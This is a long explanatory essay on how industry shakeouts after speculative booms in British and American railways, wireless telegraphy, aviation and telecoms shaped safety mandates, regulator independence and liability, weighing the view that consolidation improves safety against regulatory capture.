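# How industry shakeouts after speculative booms changed safety regulation in railways, telecoms and aviation

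## Booms, shakeouts and the ways safety is governed

Railways, telecommunications and aviation all grew in bursts of speculative investment. Private investors put in more money than the traffic could repay, share prices collapsed, and a smaller group of companies ended up with the networks. Economists call the period after such a boom a shakeout, when many firms fail, sell out or merge and few new ones enter. Shakeouts usually lead to consolidation, with fewer firms holding the industry's assets or customers. Legislators wrote many of the safety rules for trains, ships' radios and airliners in the years around these shakeouts. Whether having fewer and larger operators made those rules stronger or weaker is still open to argument.

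The question has come back with artificial intelligence. Well before the market fall that began in autumn 2026, commentators were comparing investment in AI data centres with investment in railways in the 1840s and fibre-optic networks in the 1990s. One example is *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?*, an article from the AI news site Transformer.

### How overbuilding leads to fewer firms

A railway or cable network costs a great deal to build before it earns any revenue, and its owner can recover little of that money by selling it, since a cutting through a hill has few other uses. In Britain, a mile of line cost about £40,000 by 1850, according to *The Growth and Impact of Railways* on the teaching site The Peel Web, partly because landowners held out for high prices. Running one more train on finished track costs very little by comparison.

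During a boom, several companies build lines between the same places. Each may suspect that there is not enough traffic for all of them but build anyway, because otherwise a rival will take the route. If a line costs F a year in interest and upkeep, regardless of traffic, and c for each ton it moves, then a single line carrying q tons a year breaks even at a price of c + F/q. If a second line takes half of that traffic, each line needs a price of c + 2F/q to break even. But either company gains by carrying an extra ton at any price above c, so competition pushes the price down even though the break-even price has risen.

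Daggett (1908), in *Railroad Reorganization*, a financial history of the big American railroad failures, describes rate wars between Chicago and the Atlantic coast. After the Baltimore & Ohio reached Chicago in 1874, five independent lines competed for the same freight. The rate for carrying 100 pounds of grain from Chicago to New York fell from 60 cents in December 1873 to 30 cents by March 1875. An agreement among the companies raised it to 45 cents, but by May 1876 it had fallen to 20. Further agreements in 1877 and 1878 also failed to hold, and in the war of 1881 the rate reached 12½ cents.

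A company that raised its capital from shareholders can answer a price war by cutting the dividend, but one that borrowed still owes interest. Daggett found that the troubled American lines had high fixed charges in common, usually along with heavy short-term debt. Default follows, but the excess capacity remains. A bankrupt railway keeps running trains, often while a court holds off its creditors, so its competitors still face the same pressure on rates. That pressure eases when a new owner buys the lines at a price that reflects the loss and owns enough of the competing routes to stop cutting rates. The *Railway Times* predicted in 1844 that two companies at war would not ruin themselves for the public's benefit but "would of course coalesce at their expense".

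### The Railway Mania of the 1840s

The British case is the best documented, and it departs from the pattern in some important ways. Before the Railway Mania of the 1840s, Britain had a smaller railway boom in the mid-1830s, when Parliament authorised 59 new companies. That boom ended in a crash, but many of its projects later did well. *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), a study of the Mania, argues that this experience misled people in the 1840s, who thought investors in the earlier crash had lost their nerve too soon.

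By 1843 just over 40 companies ran the railway network, averaging 36 miles of track each. Good harvests and strong economic growth then filled the trains, and most of the large companies raised their dividends. A company needed an Act of Parliament to build a new railway, because it had to be able to force landowners to sell, so the mileage Parliament sanctioned is a fair measure of the excitement. It sanctioned 91 miles in 1843, 805 in 1844, 2,700 in 1845 and 4,538 in 1846, but only 8 in 1850.

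A government Railway Board might have slowed this down. It looked at the schemes of 1844 as parts of one national network and wanted Parliament to ration them. Parliament ignored about 35% of its recommendations, and the Board lasted only until July 1845. That autumn, the promoters of an estimated 1,263 new railways were trying to file their plans before the November deadline.

Share prices began to fall in October 1845, well before most of the new lines had opened. *Managerial Failure in Mid-Victorian Britain?* (Campbell and Turner, 2015), the main quantitative study of the companies themselves, reports that by April 1850 share prices were 66% below their peak. Construction continued through the fall, and spending on it peaked in 1847 at about £44 million, when the national budget was about £50 million. Odlyzko explains that companies had already spent so much that finishing a line for a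 small return was better than abandoning it for none. The novelist Charlotte Brontë held shares in the York & North Midland that had risen from £50 to £120 but were at £20 at the end of 1849.

Railways carried 2.7 times as many passengers in 1850 as in 1842, but receipts from them were only 2.1 times as high. To see how much of this was due to competition, Campbell and Turner used the railway timetables for 1843 and 1850 to check by computer whether travellers could still make their journey if each stretch of line were removed in turn. The share of stretches with no substitute fell from 67% in 1843 to 29% in 1850. Average fares fell in every class, and dividends dropped from 7.0% of the shares' face value in 1847 to 2.7% at the end of 1850. Official statistics give a lower figure of 1.83% for ordinary shareholders alone. *The railway mania of the 1860s and financial innovation* (Odlyzko,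 2024) compares that figure with the 10% investors had dreamed of.

The established companies responded by merging and by building still more. Campbell and Turner estimated that if the companies of 1843 had neither merged nor expanded while others built the new lines, they would on average have faced no outside competitor on 46% of their routes. With mergers alone the figure would have been 55%, and with both the mergers and the new building it was 66%. On this reading the expansion was a costly but sensible defence. McCartney (2024), in *Managerial Failure in early Victorian Britain*, disputes this explanation of the expansion because the established railways started it as well as carrying out most of it, which makes it harder to describe as a reaction to newcomers.

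The British shakeout produced a small group of big regional networks fairly quickly, but many small companies survived alongside them for decades. The 44 established companies of 1843 had become 25 by 1850, and the largest, the London & North Western, had more paid-up capital than the Bank of England. But 37 new companies were also operating by then, so the total number went up. Fifteen companies held 61% of the country's railway capital in 1850 and 80% in 1870. The share of the five largest, however, changed little between 1844 and 1912, as Campbell and Turner acknowledge, although many journeys became monopolies again after the 1850s.

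It did not run through bankruptcy either. Parliament had limited how much a railway could borrow, and in 1850 loans made up less than a quarter of the industry's capital, so shareholders absorbed the losses. Odlyzko found that railway bankruptcy was essentially unheard of in Britain until the financial crisis of 1866. This matters for safety because a company that has stopped paying dividends may still be able to pay for repairs.

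### Four later episodes

American railroads borrowed far more, and their boom of the 1880s ended in widespread receivership, in which a court-appointed manager runs an insolvent company while its creditors settle their claims. Builders added about 70,000 miles during the decade and took the network to some 163,600 miles in 1890, much of it in competing lines. The Philadelphia & Reading failed in February 1893, and a general panic followed. By Daggett's count, courts took over more than 27,000 miles of railroad in 1893 alone. *The Railroads*, an encyclopedia entry, gives a total of nearly 200 companies and 41,000 miles after the panic. Foreclosure sales covered 40,503 miles between 1894 and 1898. There had been more than a thousand companies, but by 1906 seven groups controlled about two-thirds of the mileage. E. G. Campbell (1968), in a history of the reorganisations, links the first great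 combinations to the transfer of control to a small group of bankers.

The wireless telegraphy boom in the United States was much smaller, and perhaps half a dozen firms mattered. From about 1901 promoters sold shares to the public in companies that planned to send radio messages, mainly between ships and the shore, but few of these companies had enough paying customers to justify their share prices. The biggest, United Wireless, collapsed after federal prosecutors won mail fraud convictions against its officers in 1911. In 1912 the American arm of the Marconi company took over its stations and came to dominate ship-to-shore service.

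Aviation boomed after Charles Lindbergh flew the Atlantic alone in May 1927. Shares in Wright Aeronautical, which had built his engine, rose from $69 to $289 during 1928. More than thirty airlines were in business when the stock market crash of 1929 ended the boom. The government did much to consolidate them. Airlines have lower sunk costs than railways because they can sell their aircraft to other operators. Most carriers at the time depended on mail contracts to survive. Walter Brown, the Postmaster General, used a 1930 law to steer those contracts to large operators, and three holding companies came to control 24 of the 27 contracts.

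The telecoms boom followed the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which opened local and long-distance service to competition. Odlyzko puts the cost of the new long-haul fibre networks in the United States on the order of $100 billion. He told Transformer that companies justified the spending with the belief that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. After the crash of 2000 to 2002, the remaining large firms bought one another. The seven regional telephone companies descended from the old Bell monopoly at the start of 1996 had become three by the end of 2006, and two of those had also bought the largest long-distance carriers.

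| Core episode | Boom | Crash | Main survivors | Safety regulator at the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British railways | 1844–46 | October 1845 to 1850 | London & North Western, Great Western, Midland, North Eastern (merged 1854) | Board of Trade inspectors from 1840; Commissioners of Railways 1846–51 |
| US railroads | 1880s | 1893–97 | Morgan, Vanderbilt, Pennsylvania, Hill and Harriman groups | State commissions; Interstate Commerce Commission for brakes and couplers, from 1893 |
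| US wireless telegraphy | About 1901–10 | 1910–12 | American Marconi | Department of Commerce and Labor, from 1911 |
| US aviation | 1927–29 | From October 1929 | United, American, TWA, Eastern | Aeronautics Branch, Department of Commerce |
| US telecoms | 1996–2000 | 2000–02 | Verizon, AT&T (the former SBC), Qwest | Federal Communications Commission; state utility commissions |

Several later consolidations are useful only as comparison cases. Airlines in the United States merged heavily after Congress ended federal control of fares and routes in 1978, and Parliament pushed Britain's railways into four regional companies under an Act of 1921. Neither change came just after a speculative boom and crash, so these cases cannot show how a crash affects regulation. They can still help to show whether having fewer firms goes with better or worse safety, often with better accident data than any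 Victorian source offers.

### Three ways to govern safety

Governments have relied mainly on three instruments. One is the safety mandate, a legally binding duty to adopt a device, practice or test, together with the inspection needed to enforce it. Recommendations, such as a circular urging better brakes, and voluntary industry standards are not mandates. Between 1840 and 1889, British railway law moved from allowing inspectors to examine lines to making safety equipment compulsory.

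Safety governance also depends on the regulator's independence, meaning its ability to reach and enforce decisions that the industry dislikes. That independence depends on who appoints the officials, where the budget comes from, whether inspectors must rely on the companies for information, and where those inspectors go to work afterwards. Enforcement can weaken even when the statute stays the same, for example if the office that enforces it loses half its staff.

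The third instrument is the liability regime, the rules that decide who must compensate for harm, on what proof, up to what limit and from what funds. Liability is supposed to deter carelessness by making it expensive, but this works badly on a company that is judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay the damages it causes. Shakeouts create such companies and then replace them with richer ones. The three instruments need not change together. A merged company may be able to pay its victims and also be well placed to persuade legislators to cap what it owes them.

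Safety regulation in railways and aviation aims to prevent collisions, derailments and crashes. Telecoms equipment itself hurts few people, and the danger is mostly that a call for help fails. Before 1912, a distress signal at sea could fail because nobody was listening for it, or because an operator working for a competing company had no duty to relay it. On land, an emergency number such as 911 may not connect, or an outage may cut off a hospital or a whole region. Deaths from these failures are rarely recorded as telecoms accidents, since the person dies of a heart attack or a fire. Regulators therefore count outages and failed calls, which are hard to compare with fatalities per passenger mile.

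### What five cases can and cannot show

There are only five episodes, and four of them are American. All five ended in consolidation by definition, so the set includes no boom that left its industry as fragmented as before. In Britain, a third railway mania in the 1860s attracted about as much capital as that of the 1840s and ended in the crashes of 1866 and 1867. Later changes in British railway safety therefore followed two shakeouts and should not be credited to the earlier one alone.

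Accident figures are also hard to interpret. Travel became safer over the long run partly because rails, signals, engines and weather forecasts improved, and some of that would have happened under any ownership. Raw death counts, on the other hand, can hide improvements in safety. Passenger numbers in Britain nearly tripled between 1842 and 1850, and when traffic grows that fast, more people may die on the railways even as each journey becomes safer. Comparisons need at least rates per mile or per journey, but these are often missing or unreliable for the earliest episodes.

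The hardest problem in isolating the effect of a shakeout is that law, price regulation and market structure tended to change at once. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 rewrote competition rules and set off the telecoms boom. In aviation, the federal government licensed pilots and aircraft, paid the airlines through the mail and chose which of them would grow, all within a few years. Congress passed its railroad brake and coupler law in March 1893, after the first big failure of that year but before the general panic. A before-and-after comparison therefore proves little. Better evidence comes from the order of events, from comparing firms that had different debts or sizes but faced the same rules, and from what companies and regulators were doing at the time.

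There are three competing explanations for how safety regulation changed after shakeouts. The first is that consolidation helps safety, because a few large, solvent operators can afford the equipment and agree on common standards, and they have more to lose from an accident. The second is that consolidation harms safety through regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. The third is that market structure matters much less than focusing events, which are sudden, visible disasters that put a known problem at the top of the political agenda whoever owns the industry.

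## The view that consolidation makes an industry safer

Many of the companies that a boom leaves behind are small, new and in debt, and they compete mainly on price. Supporters of consolidation expect a few large operators to run the same trains or aircraft more safely, and not only because they would have more money.

### Why size might help

Much safety spending is a fixed cost. An airline that wants to study the recorded data from its own flights needs software, analysts and a reporting procedure whether it owns ten aircraft or a thousand. Suppose such a programme costs S a year and lowers the chance of an accident on each flight by d, and an accident costs the airline L. An airline with q flights a year then saves d × L × q a year on average, so the programme pays only if q is greater than S/(d × L). Airlines below that size will do without it unless the law requires it, but two of them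 can pass the threshold by merging. The argument is weaker for equipment that every vehicle needs, such as a brake on each wagon, because its cost grows with the fleet.

Large companies may also find it easier to keep spending on safety in bad years. In *Fear of Flying?*, a review of the economics of airline safety, Rose (1991) suggests that they have better access to capital, that the public may know more about their safety and that federal inspectors may watch them more closely. In her own data, low profits went with worse safety mainly at small and mid-sized airlines.

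An airline also loses future customers after an accident, and a national brand has more of them to lose. Rose reviews several attempts to measure this effect. Borenstein and Zimmerman studied 62 fatal accidents with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985, and found that the airline's shares fell by an average of 1.3% on the next trading day, a loss of about $12 million in 1990 dollars. Passengers hardly reacted while the government still controlled fares. In 13 accidents after 1978, the airline lost traffic equal to 10% to 15% of one month's volume, most of it within two months, though Rose cautions that this estimate is very imprecise. Insurers also raised premiums after crashes caused by pilot error. How much these penalties deter carelessness depends on how well travellers judge the danger, and Moses and Savage, in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, were unsure whether people overestimate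 or underestimate the chance of a crash.

A big brand can raise the standards of smaller partners too. Commuter airlines in the 1970s had far more accidents than jet airlines, but those in the Allegheny commuter system, which flew under a large airline's name, matched the jets' safety record.

Another argument for consolidation is that it makes shared equipment easier to standardise. Railway wagons travel over several companies' lines, and when those companies use different couplers or brakes, workers have to cope with the mismatch. A merged company can require the same equipment on all its lines. But independent companies can also work to one standard, as airlines do under the common safety audit run by IATA, the international airline association. ITTN's *IATA Figures Show 2025 was a Very Safe Year for Air Transport* reports that airlines on the audit's register had 0.98 accidents per million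 flights in 2025, against 2.55 for the others. Safer airlines may be more likely to sign up, so the gap may overstate the audit's effect.

Finally, mergers leave inspectors with fewer companies to learn about, each with its own manuals, maintenance programme and managers. In 1996 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had about 2,500 inspectors for some 7,300 scheduled airliners, 4,900 repair stations and 665,000 active pilots, according to *New Airlines Illustrate Long-Standing Problems in FAA's Inspection Program* (1996), a report by GAO, the auditing arm of Congress. Between 1990 and 1994 inspectors examined new airlines with large aircraft about three times as often as established ones, but GAO found no clear pattern in inspection frequency that separated airlines with problems from those without.

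### The airlines that deregulation let in

American airlines provide some of the best evidence for this view, because the end of federal control in 1978 let in many new companies and competition then removed most of them. Barnett and Higgins, whose figures Rose reports, compared the airlines that already existed in 1978 with 19 new jet airlines. From 1979 to 1986, a passenger's risk of death was 1 in 11.8 million flights on the established airlines and 1 in 870,000 on the new ones, more than 13 times as high.

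That gap is based on very few crashes. Only three of the 19 newcomers had any passenger deaths, each in a single accident. Oster (2012), in a similar count, attributes the fatal accidents to World, Midwest Express and Air Florida, and World had been flying charters before 1978. Studies of all accidents, including minor ones, mostly found no significant difference between new and old airlines. Rose cites one in which the newcomers' accident rate was about half that of the established carriers, possibly because inspectors were watching the newcomers closely.

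Most of the 19 had gone out of business by 1991. Larger airlines also bought many new or formerly local carriers. Continental absorbed People Express and New York Air, and Southwest bought Muse Air, Morris Air and, much later, AirTran. Rose's earlier research suggests why this might improve safety even if size itself has no effect. Airlines with more operating experience had fewer fatal accidents, and a shakeout tends to remove the youngest airlines.

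New airlines again had a worse safety record than established ones in the early 1990s. GAO counted 79 airlines with less than five years' experience between 1990 and 1994. Those flying large aircraft had 1.35 accidents per 100,000 departures, against 0.30 for established airlines flying large aircraft. New and established commuter airlines had similar accident rates, at 0.48 and 0.46. New airlines also had more minor incidents. FAA officials did not know why, but thought these airlines might have expanded their fleets faster than they could train staff and maintain aircraft.

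### ValuJet and the FAA's two duties

ValuJet, a low-fare airline that began flying in 1993, became the best-known example. The FAA opened a special 120-day review of the airline in February 1996 because of its rapid growth and the number of safety-related incidents it had had early that year, FlightGlobal reported. On 2 May the FAA concluded in an analysis of low-cost airlines that ValuJet "dominates the accident data", according to Government Executive's *In Wake of ValuJet Crash, More Turbulence* (1996). Time's *Does Air Safety Have a Price?* reported that low-cost airlines as a group, excluding Southwest, had a far higher accident rate than the major carriers.

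Nine days after that analysis, ValuJet Flight 592 caught fire and crashed in the Florida Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. A maintenance contractor had sent old oxygen generators, which can become extremely hot, as cargo without their safety caps. David Hinson, the head of the FAA, told a Senate committee three days later that low-cost airlines were no less safe than the majors. ValuJet stopped flying in June and resumed in September. In 1997 it merged with AirTran's parent company and took the AirTran name, so its reputation was under threat for less time than a national carrier's might have been.

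Supporters of consolidation can fairly cite ValuJet as the kind of airline that mergers remove. But the FAA already had figures showing that ValuJet was dangerous, and having fewer airlines to watch would not have helped if officials were reluctant to act on what they knew.

Critics blamed that reluctance on the agency's legal duties. The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 had made it responsible for both regulating safety and promoting civil aviation. After the crash, Transportation Secretary Federico Peña asked Congress to reconsider this "dual mandate", as Lunken explains in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA's Original 'Dual Mandate'?*. In October 1996 Congress named safety and security as the highest priorities in air commerce and removed the word "promoting" from the FAA's list of aims.

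The change was smaller than it sounds, because the list still included encouraging and developing civil aeronautics. The U.S. legislators who settled the final text wrote in their conference report that they did not intend to change the FAA's organisation or functions. They presented the amendment as a response to public perceptions of a conflict.

Another clause of the same law may have mattered more for daily safety work. It lets the FAA keep voluntary safety reports confidential when publishing them would discourage further reports. Airlines and their staff can then report mistakes and near misses to a common body that learns from all of them, without the airlines having to merge.

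### Four big airlines and the accident record

Delta bought Northwest in 2008, United and Continental combined in 2010, Southwest bought AirTran in 2011, and American merged with US Airways in 2013. These four groups carried 76% of domestic passengers in the first half of 2024, according to *Comments to the Departments of Justice and Transportation Regarding Competition* (2025) by ITIF, a think tank that defends the mergers. ITIF argues that national shares are a poor measure of competition because airlines compete route by route. National shares are more useful for assessing safety, since an airline generally trains its pilots and maintains its aircraft under one system for all its routes.

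The accident record after these mergers was excellent for a long time. In February 2009 a regional aircraft flying for Continental crashed near Buffalo, New York, and killed 50 people. For almost sixteen years afterwards, no accident involving an American passenger airliner killed more than one person.

Fatal airline accidents were already rare before the big American mergers. A GAO report publicised by House Transportation Committee Democrats in 2005 put the rate at less than one fatal accident per 5 million flights. The same report found 99 smaller or newer airlines that the FAA had not yet brought fully into its modern inspection system. Safety has also improved worldwide, and the American mergers can explain little of that change. IATA (2026) gives one fatal accident per 3.5 million flights for 2012 to 2016 and one per 5.6 million for 2021 to 2025.

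The quiet period ended on 29 January 2025, when an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport in Washington. All 67 people aboard died. PSA Airlines, a subsidiary of American, operated the jet. *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026), the NTSB's accident report, puts much of the blame on the FAA and the Army. The FAA's helicopter route let aircraft fly directly beneath the approach path to a runway. The agency's safety data showed repeated close encounters near the airport, and local controllers had raised concerns, but it did not act in time.

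None of this depended on the number of airlines, but two findings are relevant to the argument that consolidation improves safety. The investigators concluded that a newer collision-avoidance system could have alerted the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact. The jet lacked that system, even though its operator's parent company was one of the largest airlines in the world. The FAA also missed a danger that was evident in its own data, although it had fewer major airlines to supervise than in the 1990s.

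In November 2025 an MD-11 cargo aircraft crashed on take-off, killing three crew and eleven people on the ground, according to Airbus' *Traffic and Accidents in 2025*. Business Travel Executive reports that North America's fatality risk rose from zero in 2024 to 0.21 per million flights in 2025. This measure gives more weight to accidents that kill a larger share of those on board. One year's increase does not establish a trend, and the table below combines measures that are not strictly comparable.

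| Period | Area and measure | Rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–78 | US domestic jets, risk of death per passenger flight | 1 in 2.5 million | Rose |
| 1979–86 | US domestic jets, risk of death per passenger flight | 1 in 7.4 million | Rose |
| Reported in 2005 | US airlines, fatal accidents | Fewer than 1 per 5 million flights | House Transportation Committee Democrats |
| 2012–16 | Worldwide, fatal accidents | 1 per 3.5 million flights | IATA |
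| 2021–25 | Worldwide, fatal accidents | 1 per 5.6 million flights | IATA |
| 2024 | North America, fatality risk | 0 | Business Travel Executive |
| 2025 | North America, fatality risk | 0.21 per million flights | Business Travel Executive |

### Freight railroads after 1980

American freight railroads improved even more sharply. In the 1960s and 1970s federal regulators controlled their rates and made it hard to close unprofitable lines. Many railroads could not pay for maintenance, and some went bankrupt. The Staggers Rail Act of 1980 freed most rates, made closures easier and set deadlines for merger decisions. Over the next two decades regulators approved most proposed mergers, and by the end of the century seven large railroads remained.

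The most detailed attempt to explain the improvement is Ellig and McLaughlin's *The Regulatory Determinants of Railroad Safety* (2016). They worked at the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, a research institute that generally favours lighter regulation. Accidents on the seven railroads and their predecessors fell from more than 11,000 in 1978 to 1,867 in 2013, while the amount of freight they moved doubled. Safety rules multiplied over the same period, so Ellig and McLaughlin tried to separate the effect of the rules from that of economic deregulation.

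The study measured regulation with software that counts binding words such as "shall" and "must" in federal rules. For each part of an agency's rules, the number of binding words is multiplied by the probability that the part applies to railways, and the agency's index is the sum of these products. One index covers the Federal Railroad Administration, which makes the safety rules, and another covers the agencies that regulate rates and service. A regression then related both indices, lagged by two years, to the accident rates of eight railroads from 1978 to 2013. It controlled for the years after the Staggers Act, a time trend, economic conditions and fixed differences between companies.

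The accident rate fell from 2,292 to 358 per 100 million train-miles, and in the model the Staggers Act accounts for about 89% of that fall. Before the Act, each extra point on the safety index was associated with about one fewer accident per 100 million train-miles. Afterwards the effect was indistinguishable from zero. The paper concludes that railroads with normal commercial incentives did most of what safety regulators had wanted.

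The paper's full text is attached to McLaughlin (2022), *Mandated Reciprocal Switching May Cause More Railroad Worker Accidents and Casualties*, a public comment against a proposed rule that would have made railroads hand over some traffic to competitors. The railroads' trade association supplied the operating and financial data. Neither fact makes the result wrong, and the paper appeared in an academic journal with anonymous referees, but its design has more serious problems.

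One limitation is that the study has little data from before the Staggers Act. The accident data begin in 1978, so by the paper's summary figures only about 24 of its 274 observations, three years for each of eight railroads, come from before 1981. The first year, 1978, was also the worst in the series. The variable for the Act switches on in 1981 and stays on, so it also picks up anything else that changed permanently at about that time. When the study delayed the variable by a year or two, the results for the safety rules lost significance or changed sign.

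The paper also reports a simpler comparison of the three years before and after the Act, and describes the result as similar. But unless there is a misprint, its coefficients imply a lower accident rate in 1981 and a higher one in 1982 and 1983.

The study was designed to measure the effect of deregulation, but it includes a check that comes close to measuring the effect of consolidation. For the years before each merger, it adds together the accidents and train-miles of the companies involved, which shows whether the combined railroad did better than its parts had. Of the 16 mergers in the model, 11 have a positive long-run coefficient, meaning more accidents, and 5 have a negative one. Only four are statistically significant, one positive and three negative. The estimate for Union Pacific's purchase of Southern Pacific in 1996, which was notorious for its operating troubles, is positive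 but not significant. The study found no clear pattern and warns against using the model to judge any single merger.

Mergers could still have made railroads safer by reducing switching, the dangerous work of sorting wagons in yards. When two railroads whose lines meet end to end merge, fewer wagons have to change trains at the boundary. McLaughlin calculated that in 2019 the large railroads had 7.55 casualties per 200,000 hours of switching, against 2.79 for ordinary train operation. Switching fell as a share of train-miles after 1980, but the Staggers Act also ended a rule that let shippers force a railroad to pass wagons to a competitor, and it encouraged trains that run intact from mine to power station. The study does not separate the effects of these changes from those of the mergers.

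### How much of the improvement belongs to concentration

A rough calculation gives an upper limit on how much safer air travel could have become through the loss of weak new airlines. Barnett and Higgins's figures imply that the new jet airlines made about 5% of flights between 1979 and 1986 and accounted for some 40% of the risk. Without them, the national risk would have been 1 in 11.8 million flights instead of 1 in 7.4 million. That is a large difference, but it depends on three crashes.

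GAO's figures for 1990 to 1994 point to a much smaller effect. New airlines with large aircraft made less than 1% of all large-airline departures and, despite their high accident rate, had only four accidents. Removing them all would have lowered the accident rate of large airlines by about 3%.

Most of the improvement in American aviation safety came while the market was open to newcomers. The average risk fell by about two-thirds between 1971–78 and 1979–86. Rose found that accident rates after 1978 closely followed the trend of the previous two decades, apart from a slight rise above it after 1986. Better technology probably explains part of that trend. At the established airlines, accidents that began with equipment failure fell by 71% between 1970–78 and 1979–85, compared with 54% for all accidents. The FAA tightened its rules for commuter airlines in 1978, and their passenger fatality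 rate then fell by more than half. The agency also hired more inspectors. AviationPros put their number at 3,500 ten years after the 1996 ValuJet crash, up by about 1,000.

On the railways, profits are the strongest rival explanation for safety improvements. Railroads that could set their own rates and close loss-making lines had more money for track, whether or not they merged. Spending seems to matter, since Clarke and Loeb (2005) found that spending on safety reduced railway-related deaths. They also found that deregulation had not increased these deaths. Mergers may have added to profits, but the merger results in the Mercatus study show no consistent gain in safety.

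More recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Stout (2026) reports in *How the Railway Safety Act Risks Derailing Innovation* that the train accident rate has fallen by more than 38% over the past two decades. The only merger between two of the largest railroads in that period was between Canadian Pacific and Kansas City Southern in 2023. Stout's paper argues against new federal safety rules, and his employer, the International Center for Law & Economics, receives money from companies with interests on both sides of the issues it covers.

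## The view that consolidation weakens safety by capturing the regulator

A merged company has more money for safety equipment, but also for lawyers, lobbyists and jobs for former officials. Critics of consolidation expect it to use some of that money to weaken safety rules or block strict ones. They call this regulatory capture, and scholars have argued since the 1950s about how it happens and how to prove it.

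### How a regulator could end up serving the industry

Much of the theory goes back to a private letter that the corporate lawyer Richard Olney wrote to an American railroad president in December 1892, which *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes. Olney advised him not to seek repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC), because he thought the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while hardly supervising anything. He predicted that it would side more with the railroads as it aged and become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people".

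The letter influenced two political scientists of the 1950s. Samuel Huntington argued in *The Marasmus of the ICC* (1952) that an agency needs political allies to survive, and that the ICC had come to rely on the railroads after losing its earlier supporters. Marver Bernstein argued in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) that commissions go through a life cycle, which begins when public anger leads to a commission's creation and sustains its energetic early years. Then voters lose interest while the companies keep contesting its decisions, and the officials end up protecting the industry they once policed.

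In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, so a regulator does not have to decay before it serves them. Each company has a lot at stake in a rule, whereas the cost to each member of the public is usually too small to be worth a fight. Politicians need votes and money, and an organised industry can supply both.

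None of these theories is mainly about mergers, but Stigler's reasoning also applies to mergers. Suppose a safety rule would cost an industry R a year, and a lobbying campaign costing A a year would cut the chance of the rule passing by p. The campaign would save a company that bears a share s of the rule's cost p × s × R a year on average, so the company will pay for the whole campaign only if s is greater than A/(p × R). In an industry of forty equal companies s is 2.5%, and in an industry of four it is 25%. A merger can therefore make lobbying worthwhile, just as it can make a flight-data programme worthwhile. Smaller companies can share the bill through a trade association, though each is tempted to let the others pay.

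Companies do not always lobby for weaker safety rules, because strict ones can keep newcomers out. Stigler was most interested in regulation that has this effect. The economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to the limits on cotton dust once they had paid to comply. He inferred that they valued the rules as a barrier to new competitors. Carpenter and Moss doubt this, because inertia or public support could also explain why nobody changed the rules.

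In corrosive capture, companies instead press to weaken or remove regulation. Moss and Carpenter, in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of the same book, think this kind is probably now more common. So even if consolidation leads to capture, the rules might become stricter or looser. Most critics who worry about safety have corrosive capture in mind.

### What would count as proof

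Carpenter and Moss define capture as regulation that the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly turns away from the public interest and towards its own. To prove it, a critic has to give a falsifiable account of what the public interest required, then show that policy moved from there towards what the industry wanted and that the industry's deliberate efforts plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift. A rule that happens to suit the companies doesn't prove capture, and neither does Olney's letter, which records only what one railroad lawyer expected the ICC to do.

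One frequently cited case of capture in telecommunications fails this test. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission refused to widen the broadcast band, and writers on capture commonly attribute this to the quiet influence of existing stations. David Moss and Jonathan Decker looked for evidence of this influence and found essentially none. Every major interest group, from listeners to manufacturers, had supported the decision.

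Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Suppose a regulation brings benefits B at a cost K, and industry influence reduces the net benefit by C. Capture is weak if B − K − C is above zero, because the public still gains from the regulation, and the sensible response is to reduce C. If the result is below zero, capture is strong, and the public would be better off abolishing the regulation or replacing it completely. They suspect that weak capture is widespread and strong capture is rare.

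*What Is Regulatory Capture?*, a review in New Rambler Review, calls Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture exceptionally demanding, because people disagree about what the public interest is. Carpenter and Moss admit that even their best American example, the board that controlled entry to the airline industry until deregulation, does not fully meet it. Carpenter has suggested on ProMarket that the aims legislators wrote into the statute could serve as a more workable benchmark for the public interest. This works less well where companies may have influenced the statute itself, as in Victorian Britain.

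### British inspectors who could only advise

For four decades after the British railway boom and shakeout of the 1840s, the government mostly advised railway companies on safety. Its advice came to centre on three pieces of equipment.

The block system divides a line into sections and admits only one train to each at a time. A signalman holds the next train until his colleague at the far end of the section telegraphs that the last one has left it. Before the block system, signalmen generally let a set number of minutes pass between trains, which gave little protection if the train in front had stopped. Interlocking connects the levers that work signals with those that work points, the movable rails where tracks meet, so that a signalman cannot signal a train onto a route that is wrongly set. A continuous brake acts on the whole train at once, and an automatic one also comes on by itself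 if the train breaks apart.

In 1840 Parliament gave the Board of Trade, the government department for commerce, the power to inspect railways. *Committee of the Privy Council for trade and plantations 1786-1870* (Sainty, 1974), a register of officials, lists the inspectors. They were officers of the Royal Engineers, so they came from the army, not the companies. Some officials later moved into the industry. Samuel Laing, the railway department's law clerk from 1840, went on to chair the London, Brighton & South Coast company, and Henry Tyler, an inspector from 1853, became president of a Canadian railway. But Tyler had pressed in his reports for safer working conditions for railwaymen, so his later career is weak evidence that he had been lenient with the companies.

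The department's advice seemed to work at first. Its report for 1841, reprinted in The Peel Web's *Railway accidents*, counted 17 rear-end collisions between August 1840 and April 1841, and five in the next nine months. The officials attributed much of the drop to better signals, lamps and timetables, which their own Inspector General had recommended.

During the Railway Mania both Houses of Parliament wanted a stronger railway regulator. Hansard's *Railway Legislation* records that in 1846 the Chancellor of the Exchequer told the Commons that several committees, including the one on railway amalgamations, had asked for a separate railway department. That year Parliament created the Commissioners of Railways, with five posts, three of them salaried, but one of the unpaid posts was never filled. From 1848 the president of the Board of Trade also headed the Commission, and in 1851 Parliament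 abolished it and returned its work to the Board.

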